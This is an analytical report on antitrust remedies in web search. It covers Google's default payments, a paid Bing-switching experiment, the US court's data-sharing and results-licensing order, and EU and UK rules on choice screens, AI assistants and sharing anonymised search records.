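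Smaller engines struggle to outbid Google because they earn less from each user. Suppose a browser has a million users, and Google earns $30 a year from each and gives the browser 40%, or $12 million. Suppose also that if the browser made a rival its default, 40% of the users would return to Google and the rival would earn $20 a year from each of the remaining 600,000. That is also $12 million, so the rival would have to hand over all its revenue just to match Google's payment. Sridhar Ramaswamy of Neeva testified that Google's payments "basically freeze the ecosystem in place".

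### An experiment that paid people to use Bing

Google says people choose it because it is better. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of Google's lead comes from quality and how much from habit and defaults. In spring 2024 the researchers recruited American adults who used Chrome or Microsoft's Edge on a computer, through Prolific, a site that pays study participants. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used, and 1,461 of them kept it for two months. About 96% started as Google users, and the researchers randomly divided these users into four groups.

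- The control group received only instructions about bookmarks.
- The active-choice group had to state which engine they wanted as their default, and received help with setting it.
- A third group received an offer of $10 to use Bing for two days, and then heard no more about it.
- The largest group received an offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks. They then had to choose a default, with no money at stake.

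| Group | Bing's share of searches while payments lasted | Bing's share later in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no payment | 1% |
| Active choice | no payment | 2.5% |
| Offered money for two weeks, then asked to choose | 60% | 22% |
| Offered money for two days, then left alone | 73% | 40% |

Asking Google users to choose a search engine had almost no effect, as only 1.2% picked Bing. Trying Bing had a much larger effect. Of the people paid $10 to switch for two weeks, 33% kept Bing when they had to choose again. In a later survey of those who kept it, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

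Bing kept even more users when nobody asked them to choose again. Among people who accepted the two-day offer, Bing still had 46% of searches after two months. Of those still using Bing, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

The payments also showed how strongly people preferred Google. An offer of $1 moved 31% of searches to Bing for two weeks, which means many people were nearly indifferent between the two. Even with an offer of $25, about a quarter of searches stayed on Google.

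Allcott and colleagues used these results to model how different policies would affect US desktop search, counting only Google and Bing. The last column gives the estimated gain or loss to users in dollars, based on how much money it took to make people switch.

| Policy | Google's share | Gain or loss per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | none |
| Choice screen in Chrome only | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
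| Choice screen in Chrome and Edge | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.0% | −$72.91 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.2% | +$0.06 |

A choice screen in both browsers would slightly raise Google's share, because many Edge users use Bing only because it is the default and would switch away from it. Making Bing the default everywhere would cut Google's share most, but it would leave people who strongly prefer Google and never change back much worse off. An estimated third or so of users never reconsider their default. A trial period followed by a choice would avoid most of that harm but would be difficult to implement.

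The model predicts that data sharing would barely change market shares, for two reasons. First, the researchers estimated from Bing's logs that access to Google's data would raise the proportion of searches in which users click Bing's top result from 23.5% to 24.8%. Second, people seemed to care little about modest changes in quality. When the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, Bing's share fell by 3.4 percentage points, a drop that could have been due to chance.

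The researchers call their estimate for data sharing more speculative than their other findings. The experiment could not rule out a loss of up to nine points from worse results, and their logs covered only new queries. Bing already has far more data than most of the companies that a sharing order is meant to help. In the researchers' formula, each doubling of data adds about the same amount to the click rate, so an engine with a hundredth of Google's data would gain roughly twice as much as Bing. That gain would still be small, but it would go to an engine with weaker results.

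The study's other findings have limits too. The participants were younger and better educated than the average American, and people who take surveys for money may respond more readily to $10. The study left out phones, where the court found that defaults have a stronger effect. Three of the authors had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had been a litigation consultant for Google. Microsoft supplied the Bing logs.

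### What the US judgment forbids

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) lets Google pay for defaults but limits what it can demand in return. Google may not require a phone maker to install Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or any of Google's generative AI products as a condition of licensing Google Play, Android's app store. It also may not pay a phone maker or wireless carrier to keep out a rival's search engine, browser or AI product. A manufacturer could therefore sell a phone with both Google Search and ChatGPT installed and still collect Google's payments.

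Google must also buy each position separately. It can't make its payment for the search box depend on the phone maker putting Gemini on that phone or any other. Contracts that pay for placement must end within a year, so rivals can bid every year.

A separate clause applies to Apple and names Safari, Siri and Spotlight, the iPhone's built-in search. Apple can accept payment for making Google the default in Safari on the iPhone and still choose another company's service as the default for Siri, private browsing or Safari on the Mac. It must also be free to promote rival search engines and AI products. The clause covers payments to Apple for a default, but not an arrangement in which Apple pays Google for a model and runs it inside Siri, although that would also put Google's technology in front of iPhone users who had not chosen it.

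Google had offered many of these limits itself, and Mehta did not expect them to restore competition on their own. He thought distributors would probably keep Google as their main default because it had the best search engine and could pay the most. Eddy Cue testified that Apple had to pick what was best for its customers, and "today, that is still Google". The limits may matter more for AI assistants, because phone makers have not yet settled on one.

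### What the judge refused to order

The plaintiffs wanted a ban on nearly all of Google's search payments to distributors. Mehta agreed that a ban might open the market and even encourage Apple to enter it, but he rejected it because of how he expected distributors to respond. If they kept Google as the default without payment, Google would get the same searches at a fraction of the cost, saving tens of billions of dollars on Apple alone. If they switched to a weaker engine, many users would go back to Google, and the new supplier would pay distributors less because it no longer had to outbid Google.

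Either way, distributors would lose money. The judge said this could reduce competition from small browser developers, lead Apple to release fewer new products, and raise phone prices. He could not say that any of these would happen, but he thought the risk was large enough to refuse the ban. The investment flowing into AI was another reason he refused it.

If distributors would keep Google even without payment, as he predicted, it is unclear why Google pays so much. One plausible reason is that the money also discourages partners from promoting or building an alternative, an effect that a ban would remove over time. He acknowledged this by limiting his prediction to the short term. The experiment only partly supports his other prediction. More than half of the searches by people who took the two-day offer were back on Google within two months, but a distributor that changed its default could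 still expect to keep many users on the new engine.

A payment ban would leave Google as the default in Chrome, because Google owns the browser and doesn't need to pay for its place there. Only a sale of Chrome, or a rule about Google's own products, would change that. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a payment ban would halve Google's share, although Allcott and colleagues use a scenario with Bing as the default in every browser to approximate a ban.

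The plaintiffs asked for a sale of Chrome. Courts require stronger proof that illegal conduct caused a monopoly before they break up a company, and after two trials Mehta did not find that proof. Google's contracts had helped to preserve its monopoly, but so had good engineering and a trusted brand, and nobody had alleged that the default in Chrome was itself illegal. He also thought a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky". Chrome relies on Google for signing in, storing data and blocking dangerous sites, and a buyer would have to rebuild these services. For similar legal reasons, he rejected a plan to force a sale of Android after five years if competition had not recovered.

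Mehta argued against choice screens, saying that courts should not redesign products and that the case concerned Google's contracts with other companies. He doubted that the screens would work, noting that the plaintiffs' own economists did not expect them to change the market soon. In the EU, which has required choice screens on Android since 2020, Google's share had barely changed.

He also declined to stop Google from favouring Gemini in Chrome, because its competitors do the same with their own products. Meta puts its AI into Instagram and WhatsApp, and Microsoft puts Copilot into Edge. Unlike Google, neither company has been found by a court to have monopolised search.

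### The appeal over payments

State enforcers have asked the appeals court to ban payments for defaults. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their argument that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". They rely on a legal rule, which Mehta accepted, that a remedy must take away what the defendant gained by breaking the law, and he had counted revenue among those gains. The Justice Department is also challenging his decision to allow the payments.

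The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* argues that the ruling's remedies do not meaningfully address the conduct at the centre of the case. It also reports the concern that Google can keep using monopoly profits to outbid everyone else. The one-year limit doesn't remove that concern, since Google can outbid them again every year.

The strongest reply is that Mehta did consider the point. He wrote that he had to weigh harm to companies and consumers outside the search market, even if that meant giving up a remedy that could help competition. The states therefore have to show that he weighed the harms wrongly, which is harder than showing that payments protect Google. Appeals courts usually give trial judges considerable discretion over remedies.

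### Choice screens in the European Union

A choice screen asks people to pick a search engine or browser from a list. The EU requires both kinds, and the evidence on them differs. The evidence on search screens largely supports Mehta's doubts. In *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two*, Vasquez Duque (2025) reviewed choice screens from earlier cases against Microsoft and Google and measured the Digital Markets Act's effect on the shares of Google Search and Chrome. The shifts were typically below 2%. This matches the experiment, in which most Google users chose Google again.

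The results for browsers look much better. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compares daily use of Firefox in the 27 EU countries and 43 other countries, before and after the EU's browser screens arrived in March 2024. From 15 months after then, Firefox had 113% more daily users on Apple devices than it would have had without the screens, and 12% more on Android.

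The researchers attribute the difference between the two systems mainly to how many people saw the screen. Apple showed it to existing users when they opened Safari, and later versions removed the option to postpone the choice. Google showed it mainly on new or reset Android devices. On most of those, Chrome stayed in the row of icons at the bottom of the home screen even when the owner had chosen another browser. The researchers estimate very roughly that Firefox use rose by 33% to 68% among Android users who saw a screen.

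These gains are compatible with the small shifts that Vasquez Duque found, because Firefox started with few users. It averaged about 870,000 daily users on Apple devices over the four years of the study in the EU, which has around 450 million people, so it could double without much effect on Safari or Chrome. The study has no data on other browsers, so it cannot show which ones lost users. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the authors.

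An analysis by Jan Blockx, a law professor at the University of Antwerp, relies on the same study and adds no measurements. According to PPC Land's *DMA gains Firefox 6 million EU users* (2026), he regards browsers as the one market where the Digital Markets Act has produced a clear, measured gain, and he credits the Act with an estimated 6 million additional Firefox users. That number is hard to reconcile with the study's own figures, which imply about a million extra daily users on phones and tablets. It may count selections rather than users, since Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* uses the same number for selections, and someone can select Firefox and then stop using it.

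Blockx is more pessimistic about search, arguing that even effective rules would do little to reduce Europe's dependence on American companies. The next largest engine is Microsoft's Bing, he notes, and DuckDuckGo, also American, has more European users than Germany's Ecosia or France's Qwant. This is a problem for governments that want European control over search, but not for anyone who only wants more competition.

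### The British plan to include AI assistants

The CMA wants to put AI assistants on choice screens in the UK. Under its September 2026 proposals, Google would have to offer a choice of search providers when people set up an Android phone or first open Chrome, and then ask them each year to pick a default. AI assistants that meet technical and security criteria could appear alongside search engines, according to Reuters' *Google Faces UK Push To Put AI Assistants on Android* (2026). The CMA said it was responding to "rapid developments" in how people look for information, including their growing use of ChatGPT and Perplexity, according to Telecompaper's *UK wants Google to add AI assistants to Android*.

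According to *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026), the screen would have 12 places. On computers and Apple devices, people could not skip it in Chrome, and there would be a "test-drive" of at least a week. The main obstacle in the American experiment was that people had never used the alternative. A trial period addresses this, but its effect will depend on how many people take part. The experiment's most promising policy started everyone on Bing, whereas a trial that people have to ask for may attract mostly those who already want to leave Google.

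Google opposes listing the assistants, while OpenAI supports wider eligibility, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026). Google's objection fits its argument in Brussels that assistants are not search engines. DuckDuckGo objects to the method for allocating places, which it says could favour large AI apps. There are only 12 places, so a well-known assistant could displace a small search engine. ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people without a choice screen, so it needs a place less than a small search engine does. But a list without assistants would leave out the products that people are most likely to choose over Google.

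The CMA published the responses on 26 October and has not yet made a decision. *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the CMA was still analysing them on 5 November, although it had already imposed two other requirements on Google.

### Opening Android to rival assistants

Choosing an assistant is of limited use if the phone restricts what it can do. In July 2026, the European Commission issued an order meant to give rival assistants on Android the same voice activation and access to other apps that Gemini has. Users will be able to ask their preferred assistant to book a taxi, suggest replies in a chat app, or answer a question about a place they recently visited.

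The order rests on Google's existing duty under the Digital Markets Act to let other companies' products work with Android. It could affect many people, since about 60% of EU users have an Android phone. It includes privacy and security safeguards, which matter because an assistant that can read chats and place orders can do more harm than a search engine. Google can still challenge the order in court.

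The US court restricted Google's contracts with phone makers but refused to interfere with Google's products, while the Commission regulates how Android treats competitors. Neither approach makes people change assistants, and as with search engines, many may keep the one that came with their phone even after competing assistants can do the same things.

Blockx suggests that the same duty, while helping competition on Android, could make Android itself harder to replace, because software makers who can get everything they need from it have less reason to support another operating system. For an assistant's developer, the immediate gain probably matters more, because very few people use a phone that runs neither Android nor Apple's software.

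## The US order to share search data and results

Judge Mehta let Google keep paying to be the default search engine, so a rival that wants a place on new phones still has to outbid Google or offer something better. To help rivals improve, the final judgment of 5 December 2025 requires Google to give them some of its data and sell them its search results. Mehta had written in September that sharing was more necessary because he had not banned the payments.

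The data should help a competitor build its own search engine, which takes years. The results, which the judge called a "bridge", should let it serve users well in the meantime. Google and the plaintiffs have disputed almost every detail of both.

### Who can be a Qualified Competitor

Google has to share search data and results only with companies that the plaintiffs (the Justice Department and the states) certify as Qualified Competitors. Under the judgment of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, a candidate must offer general search, search text ads or generative AI products in the United States, or be a potential entrant in one of those markets. It must meet data security standards, accept regular audits and pose no risk to national security. It must also show a plan to invest and to compete in or with the markets for search or search ads. The plaintiffs consult a Technical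 Committee of five experts before deciding. The Justice Department, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two. Google pays for the committee's work.

The judgment sets no upper limit on the size of certified companies. In an opinion issued the same day, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia named Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI as companies that would have no difficulty keeping their certification. Certified companies must reapply every year. Google had asked for this rule, warning that a firm could win certification, drop its plans to compete and put its own name on Google's results. The plaintiffs called annual renewal red tape and preferred to audit companies that looked suspicious. The judge sided with Google because an audit usually finds misuse only after the harm has happened.

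AI companies can qualify because assistants and search engines both answer questions on almost any subject, and Mehta did not want Google to extend its dominance in search to assistants. The plaintiffs' definition of a generative AI product would have covered nearly any software that uses a generative AI model, including features of Gmail and Google Photos. The final definition covers only products for which answering questions on a wide variety of topics is a main function, such as ChatGPT and Claude, and excludes programs that only generate images.

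### A snapshot of the index, without the pages

Within 30 days of a company's certification, Google must give it a snapshot of records about the pages in its web index. For each page, the competitor receives:

- an identification number, with a mark showing which pages Google treats as duplicates
- the web address
- the times when Google first saw the address and last crawled it
- Google's spam score
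- a device-type flag, which presumably separates pages made for phones from those made for computers

Google doesn't share the pages themselves, so the competitor still has to crawl the web. Common Crawl collects about three billion pages per crawl, so it would need about 100 crawls to fetch 300 billion of the pages in Google's index.

The snapshot is therefore most useful for deciding what to fetch. A newcomer can skip pages that Google considers spam or copies. It can also roughly tell which pages Google revisits often, since a page Google fetched in the past hour is probably one of them. It also learns of pages that are hard to find. A crawler that follows links will never reach a community page about Eigg that no other site links to, but Google may know the address because the owner submitted it. The newcomer may still be unable to read the page, since some publishers admit Googlebot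 and block other crawlers.

The plaintiffs wanted Google to update the records regularly. Mehta refused because he thought one release would give competitors the start they needed and years of updates would go beyond repairing the harm. He also removed data that came mainly from Google's own engineering. The remaining data is comparable to what Google once shared with Yahoo Japan under a contract, which suggests that sharing it is practical.

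### The user data behind Glue and RankEmbed

Google must also share the user data behind Glue (its log of searches and clicks) and RankEmbed (which matches pages to queries by meaning). It must release this data at least twice during the judgment's six-year term. The court will set the exact number of releases, based partly on how useful the data remains after it is altered to protect privacy. For both this data and the index snapshot, Google may charge only its marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of supplying each copy.

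A competitor will receive less data than Google uses. The judgment covers only data from users in the United States, whereas Navboost, the part of Glue that handles ordinary web results, uses searches worldwide. The judgment also covers only data that Google collects automatically from people's devices. RankEmbed learns partly from human raters' scores, which seem to fall outside the judgment, so a competitor training a similar model would probably have to pay its own raters. Google's algorithms, ranking signals and adapted language models stay private.

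The plaintiffs asked for several other kinds of data.

| What the plaintiffs wanted | What the judge ordered | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regular copies of index records | One snapshot, with fewer records | Repeated releases went further than the harm required |
| Index data from outside suppliers and partners | Nothing | No evidence that rivals could not buy it themselves |
| The Knowledge Graph | Nothing | Google does not derive it directly from user data |
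| User data used to train Gemini models | Nothing | Little evidence that Google uses it this way |
| Advertising data | Nothing | Too little evidence that it would increase competition in search ads |

Mehta's refusal to make Google share the Knowledge Graph, its database of facts, is the most open to question. The plaintiffs pointed out that Google's popularity helps to fill the database, because people send it opening hours and menus to reach the many customers who use it. Mehta replied that the illegal contracts had given Google more queries, and therefore more user data, and that the remedy should address that advantage. His distinction is consistent, but it leaves competitors without much of the local information that people search for most.

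Under the licence, competitors may use the data to answer queries and improve their algorithms, as long as they are building a search engine, search ads or an AI assistant. They may not sell the datasets or pass them on without permission from the Technical Committee or the court. Google also wanted to limit use of the data to serving people in the United States, but the judge removed that clause because a company with a single worldwide system could not easily comply. American search records could therefore improve results in Europe.

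Competitors may sell their own search results, even if Google's data helped to improve them. The order could therefore also benefit AI companies that never apply for certification. If Brave qualified and used the data to improve its ranking, assistants that buy results from Brave would get better sources.

### Buying Google's results

A Qualified Competitor can also sign a five-year licence to receive Google's search results in real time. For each query the competitor sends, Google must return its ranked web results. It must also supply spelling corrections and other help with rewriting queries, and material for maps, images, videos and information panels, to the extent that it already provides these to other customers. Google does not have to offer FastSearch, the quicker but less reliable system that grounds Gemini. Without it, competitors probably lose more speed than quality, and speed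 matters to an assistant that runs several searches before it answers.

The plaintiffs originally wanted Google to sell results at marginal cost, as it must with data. Brave, which sells results from its own index, argued against this in a brief. Once an index exists, answering one more query costs very little, so a price based on that cost would leave out most of what Google spent on building the index. Brave has to recover the cost of its index from far fewer customers and could not match such a price. This would give its customers good reason to switch to Google and discourage investors from funding another index. The judge also concluded that selling results at marginal cost would discourage new suppliers and could harm existing ones.

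The judge ordered Google to offer competitors financial terms no worse than those it gives any other customer. Google had proposed "market rates consistent with ordinary commercial terms". It objected that some partners get a discount on search results, sometimes to below marginal cost, because they also show Google's ads, and that a competitor could claim the discount without showing the ads. The judge thought this unlikely because search engines earn their money from ads.

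The judge's answer works better for DuckDuckGo than for an AI company that earns its money from subscriptions, which might well want the results without the ads. If several such companies qualified, they could obtain Google's results for less than the cost price he had rejected, and Brave would face the competition it had warned about. He left the question open until such a case arises.

Several limits on the licence protect independent suppliers. Competitors may not resell Google's results to other search engines. Google may apply its usual bans on scraping, crawling and indexing the results, and the judge agreed that competitors should not use them to train language models. Competitors may choose how to present the results, within the least restrictive terms that Google gives any customer. Google had wanted to apply its ordinary display rules, which can include a "Powered by Google" label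 and a ban on reordering results. Those rules would have made the results almost useless to an assistant, which turns them into a written answer.

The arrangement could also have given Google more data, since it sees every query that a competitor sends. The judgment bars Google from keeping or using these queries beyond the most limited use that any current agreement permits. For search ads, however, Google may use data from competitors to improve its advertising systems, as it does with other customers, so a small search engine that relies on Google's ads will help Google sell more of them.

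### The 40% cap and the 80-20 problem

In the first year, a competitor may use Google's results for no more than 40% of its annual US queries. The limit then falls over five years, at a pace the judgment leaves to the court, so that competitors gradually shift to their own technology. Google may not agree to let a competitor exceed the limit, and each competitor must submit audits of its use. Within the limit, competitors choose which queries to send.

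The size of the cap makes most sense given the 80-20 problem, which is that the last fifth of queries are mostly rare and hard to cover. A company whose index answers the other 80% can send the rare ones to Google.

Suppose a search company receives 100 million US queries a year and may send Google up to 40 million of them in the first year. If its own index answers 80% of the queries well, it needs help with 20 million. If its index answers only half well, it needs help with 50 million and has to find another source for at least 10 million. The table assumes that the cap falls by the same amount each year.

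| Year | Assumed cap | Queries Google may answer | Hard queries left over if the company's index answers 80% | Hard queries left over if it answers 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 million | 0 | 10 million |
| 2 | 32% | 32 million | 0 | 18 million |
| 3 | 24% | 24 million | 0 | 26 million |
| 4 | 16% | 16 million | 4 million | 34 million |
| 5 | 8% | 8 million | 12 million | 42 million |

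The stronger company gets enough help from Google for three years. By the fifth, it has to answer 92% of its queries without Google, so it must have learned to answer 12 million of the 20 million that were too hard for it at the start. The weaker company never gets enough help and needs a second supplier from the beginning. The judgment allows this, but Microsoft closed its public search service in 2025, so few suppliers are left. The cap therefore suits a company that already has a good index much better than one starting from nothing.

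The judge relied on testimony from potential competitors that five years would be long enough to become independent, and he noted that Brave had moved entirely to its own index within about two years. Brave's example shows that a small company can stop buying results, but not that it will then answer rare queries as well as Google does.

The 40% cap is harder to apply to AI assistants, because the judgment does not settle what counts as a query and leaves the method of counting to the court. In the CMA's 2025 figures, most ChatGPT queries did not lead to a web search. If the court counts every question, an assistant could use Google's results for all its searches and stay far below the cap. If it counts only searches, the cap would affect assistants in the same way as search engines.

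A more serious uncertainty is whether the order covers the queries that AI assistants write. Google has to answer only queries that come from human users in the United States, and the judgment excludes "synthetic queries" without defining them. An assistant rarely sends a person's own words to a search engine, and it may write a dozen queries for one answer. On a strict reading, nearly all of these would be synthetic, and an AI company could qualify for results that its product could hardly use. On a looser reading, the phrase excludes only queries that a company generates to copy Google's rankings in bulk. The looser reading fits the judge's reasoning better, since he objected to Google's display rules partly because they would not suit OpenAI. But Google could still use the wording to argue that it may refuse.

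### Google's objections

Google's main economic objection was that rivals would free-ride on its work. Its expert Kevin Murphy argued that Google would innovate less if it had to disclose the results of its investment for up to ten years, as the plaintiffs proposed. Mehta took this argument seriously. In 2004, an appeals court had rejected wider disclosure of Microsoft's technology largely for the same reason.

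The plaintiffs' expert, Dr Chipty, replied that better rivals would force Google to keep improving, and that those rivals would still need to invest to stand out from Google and from one another. Mehta added that Google depends on search advertising and has to spend billions to keep up in AI. These predictions are reasonable but not yet tested. Mehta also reduced the risk by removing Google's ranking technology from the order and limiting the number of releases, though these changes also limit what rivals can learn.

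Google also argued that the court should first work out how much of its data and revenue came from the illegal contracts. Mehta found no case that required such a calculation. He accepted that the contracts were not the only reason for Google's dominance, so the order probably gives competitors some data that Google would have collected anyway. Courts allow this because they resolve doubts about the remedy in the government's favour once it has proved a violation.

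The judge acknowledged that, even after safeguards, the user data would probably contain highly sensitive information about individuals. The plaintiffs and the Technical Committee must choose the safeguards before Google releases anything. The licence, security audits and annual renewal add protection afterwards, but none of these measures can recover leaked data. The privacy risk also affects how useful the data will be, because the rare queries that small engines most need are often the ones that could identify a person.

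Google objected to including AI companies, arguing that their products were outside the markets in the case and unrelated to the conduct that the court found illegal. ChatGPT did not exist until late 2022, so Google's exclusive contracts could hardly have denied it queries for most of the period at issue. The judge replied that Google had itself merged AI with search through AI Overviews and AI Mode. He also cited the Microsoft case, in which the courts approved a remedy that covered new products that could do a similar job to those Microsoft had suppressed.

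The Microsoft precedent best supports the bans on exclusive contracts, which stop Google from repeating its conduct with Gemini. It supports the data sharing less directly, since that gives AI companies something they had not lost. The judge reasoned that an antitrust remedy should restore competition rather than compensate particular rivals, so it matters only whether AI companies could challenge Google, and they are better placed to do so than any other group. The odd result is that the largest AI companies are the most able to use the order's help but need it least.

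### Whether the data is too little or too old

Other critics think the order leaves Google's advantages largely intact. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argued that the remedies did not match the seriousness of the offences. He works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government. He mainly objects that Mehta, like the judge in a separate case about Google's advertising technology, refused to break up the company, and he does not measure what the shared data is worth.

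The index snapshot starts to go out of date on the day a competitor receives it. It will not include pages published later, and its crawl times will soon be of little use for deciding which pages to revisit. Google's lawyer argued that a single release would still show competitors what Google thinks is important and relevant. That is true of long-lived pages such as archives, academic papers and the websites of small organisations, which answer many rare queries. For news, prices and timetables, the competitor will need a good crawler of its own.

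User data stays useful longer for some purposes than for others. If each release covered 13 months, the period that Google uses for Navboost, two releases would cover 26 of the judgment's 72 months. That could help a search engine learn which page people prefer for an unusual query whose answer rarely changes, but not for a phrase that has just taken on a new meaning. More frequent releases would reduce this problem, and the judgment allows the court to order them.

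The Cliqz experiment suggests that small companies would gain the most from the data, while Allcott and colleagues expected little improvement at Bing. But small companies will also find it hardest to meet the security standards, store the records and crawl billions of pages. Microsoft and OpenAI have the money to do all of this, so the order may help companies like them first.

### The timetable and the appeal

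Under its own terms, the judgment took effect on 3 February 2026. The dates below follow from its deadlines.

| Step | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Templates for licences to use Google's results and ads | 60 days after the judgment takes effect | 4 April 2026 |
| First progress report to the court | 90 days after it takes effect | 4 May 2026 |
| Template for the data licence | Six months after it takes effect | 3 August 2026 |
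| Index snapshot | 30 days after a company's certification | Depends on certification |
| Privacy technology for user data | Up to six months after the plaintiffs choose the safeguards | Depends on that choice |
| End of the judgment | Six years after it takes effect | February 2032 |

The judgment sets no deadline for the first release of user data. The plaintiffs must choose the safeguards, Google must build them, and the plaintiffs must then confirm that they work. Google can object to any recommendation along the way, a right the judge granted because both sides wanted it. Both sides promised to bring him only the most important disputes, but he wrote that he was sceptical.

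In October 2026, Google told the judge that the plaintiffs were trying to impose unreasonable measures that went beyond his order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Eight months after the order was due to take effect, the two sides were still arguing about what it requires. Public reports up to early December do not make clear whether a court has paused any of the sharing, whether the licence templates are ready or whether the plaintiffs have certified any company.

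The appeals are before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Google is challenging the monopoly verdict, and the plaintiffs are challenging the decision to allow payments for defaults. According to Law360, the earliest hearing date they requested was 9 December. As of 5 December, it was not clear whether the court had agreed to that date.

If Google wins its appeal, the data-sharing order will lose its legal basis. Competitors could delete the data they had received but could not easily undo the improvements they had made with it, so Google has a strong reason to want the sharing to wait for the appeal. The order could also change if the plaintiffs win on payments, because Mehta justified the sharing partly by the absence of a payment ban. If Google could no longer pay for defaults, he might decide that competitors needed less data, or he might keep both remedies.

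Delay affects the sharing of user data more than the licensing of search results. A licence for search results lasts five years from the day a company signs it, even if the judgment expires first. Google had wanted these licences to end with the judgment, and DuckDuckGo warned that this would let Google shorten them by stalling negotiations. Google has to share user data only while the judgment is in force. Unless the court extends the term, each month the parties spend arguing about safeguards leaves less time for further releases and for competitors to use them.

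## The EU order to share anonymised search records

Article 6(11) of the European Union's Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper with a search engine to share its "ranking, query, click and view data" with any rival engine that asks, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The gatekeeper must first anonymise personal data about its users. This duty has applied to Google since 7 March 2024, but it achieved very little for two years because Google's anonymisation removed most of what competitors wanted.

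### Google's first offer

Google opened a licensing programme the day before the duty took effect. Buyers could download a file each quarter covering searches in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The data was on average 4.5 months old when buyers received it. For each query, the file gave the country, the type of device, the results with their average positions, and how often people saw and clicked them. The file combined the quarter's searches, so buyers could not see what happened in any single search.

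Google applied two privacy thresholds. It included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. It gave figures for a result by country and device type only if at least five signed-in users in that group had seen the result that quarter. If fewer had, Google combined device types, and then countries, to reach five.

These rules removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries and between 30% and 40% of total query volume, according to PPC Land's account of the Commission's full reasoning. The losses closely match Google's estimate of the size of the long tail of rare queries. Google was therefore offering rivals the common queries they could already answer. The 30-user rule removes so much because people phrase unusual requests in so many ways. Over 13 months, 80% to 90% of distinct queries come from one user each.

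Those percentages are based on what Google told the Commission in December 2023. A counterproposal on the Tech Policy Press website put the losses at more than 99% of distinct queries and about 42% of volume. Nobody outside Google can check either set of figures without its logs, and even the Commission had difficulty. In March 2025 it asked for a week of Irish search data to test. It got access in July, found inconsistencies, and received a new version in September. The Commission says some of the accompanying statistics were still inconsistent.

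Only one company bought a licence under Google's offer, and it took a small sample. In January 2026 the European Commission began proceedings to specify what Google must do, and on 16 July it adopted a binding decision that replaced nearly every part of the offer.

### Why assistants count as search engines

Google wanted to keep AI assistants out of the programme. EU law defines an online search engine as a service that lets people enter queries to search, in principle, all websites, on any subject and with any kind of input, and returns results in any format. The Commission rejected Google's objections about the purpose of queries and about navigational queries. It replied that "any subject" refers to the topic of a query rather than the reason for asking it, and that assistants can link to a particular site when someone wants one.

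The Commission also looked at how the products work. The language model writes the text, while a separate component crawls, indexes, retrieves and ranks pages. The Commission considers that this component does the same job as a conventional search engine, and that it doesn't matter that it belongs to a broader service. Under the Digital Markets Act, one product can be both a virtual assistant and a search engine, although the Act lists them as separate categories, which gave Google some support. The definition of a search engine allows results in any format, so it easily covers a written answer. On 31 August 2026 the Commission took the same approach under the Digital Services Act when it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU.

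Applicants must also have provided search in the EU for two consecutive years or, if they are less than two years old, have more than €50 million in investment. Either way, they must have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. Google may reject companies that are under EU sanctions, cannot protect the data outside the EEA, or answer to a foreign state that poses a serious cyber security or data protection risk. One sign of such a risk is a law that makes companies report software flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them.

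Google asked for a threshold higher than 50,000 users, based on the smallest search engine that had qualified for its choice screen. The Commission refused because the choice-screen rule covers only the "main" providers, while Article 6(11) covers "any" provider. But 50,000 users is a lot for a start-up to attract before it has good results. Unlike the US order, the EU order cannot admit companies that are only planning to enter the market. The Commission accepts that some genuine newcomers will fall short of the threshold, and suggests that they could buy better results from search engines that have received the data.

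An assistant's developer may use the data to improve the search component, including grounding, but may not train or fine-tune a general-purpose language model on it. This boundary could be awkward in practice, because the language model often writes the search queries and chooses which pages to open. Google's records of how people reword failed searches would be good training data for writing queries, but a developer that wanted to use them would probably need a separate, smaller model for that task.

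### What each record contains

Under the new rules, Google must share records of individual searches instead of quarterly totals. Each record has four kinds of information.

- **Query:** the text the user typed, the version Google searched for after any correction, and the user's language, region and type of device.
- **Ranking:** the position of each result on the page and of the other items around it.
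- **Views:** the address of every unpaid result shown, the layout of the page, and how long the user spent looking at it.
- **Clicks:** which results the user opened and in what order, how soon they came back, and whether they hovered over, scrolled past or expanded anything.

The Commission's guiding principle is parity, meaning that Google must share the data it collects to improve its own search engine, except where anonymisation or technical limits prevent it. Google objected that Article 6(11) doesn't mention parity and that such detailed records would let rivals copy the output of its algorithms. The second objection has some merit, since a record that lists the results in order reveals how Google ranked pages for that query. The Commission partly addressed this by banning the use of the data to systematically reproduce Google's results, and Google doesn't have to share the algorithms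 themselves.

Google must share where advertisements appeared and how people behaved around them, but not the web addresses they led to. Suppose people search for "odm", which can refer to hockey or to a type of manufacturer. If 70% click a hockey advertisement, 10% an unpaid hockey link and 20% an unpaid link about manufacturers, a rival that could see only the unpaid clicks would wrongly conclude that most people wanted manufacturers.

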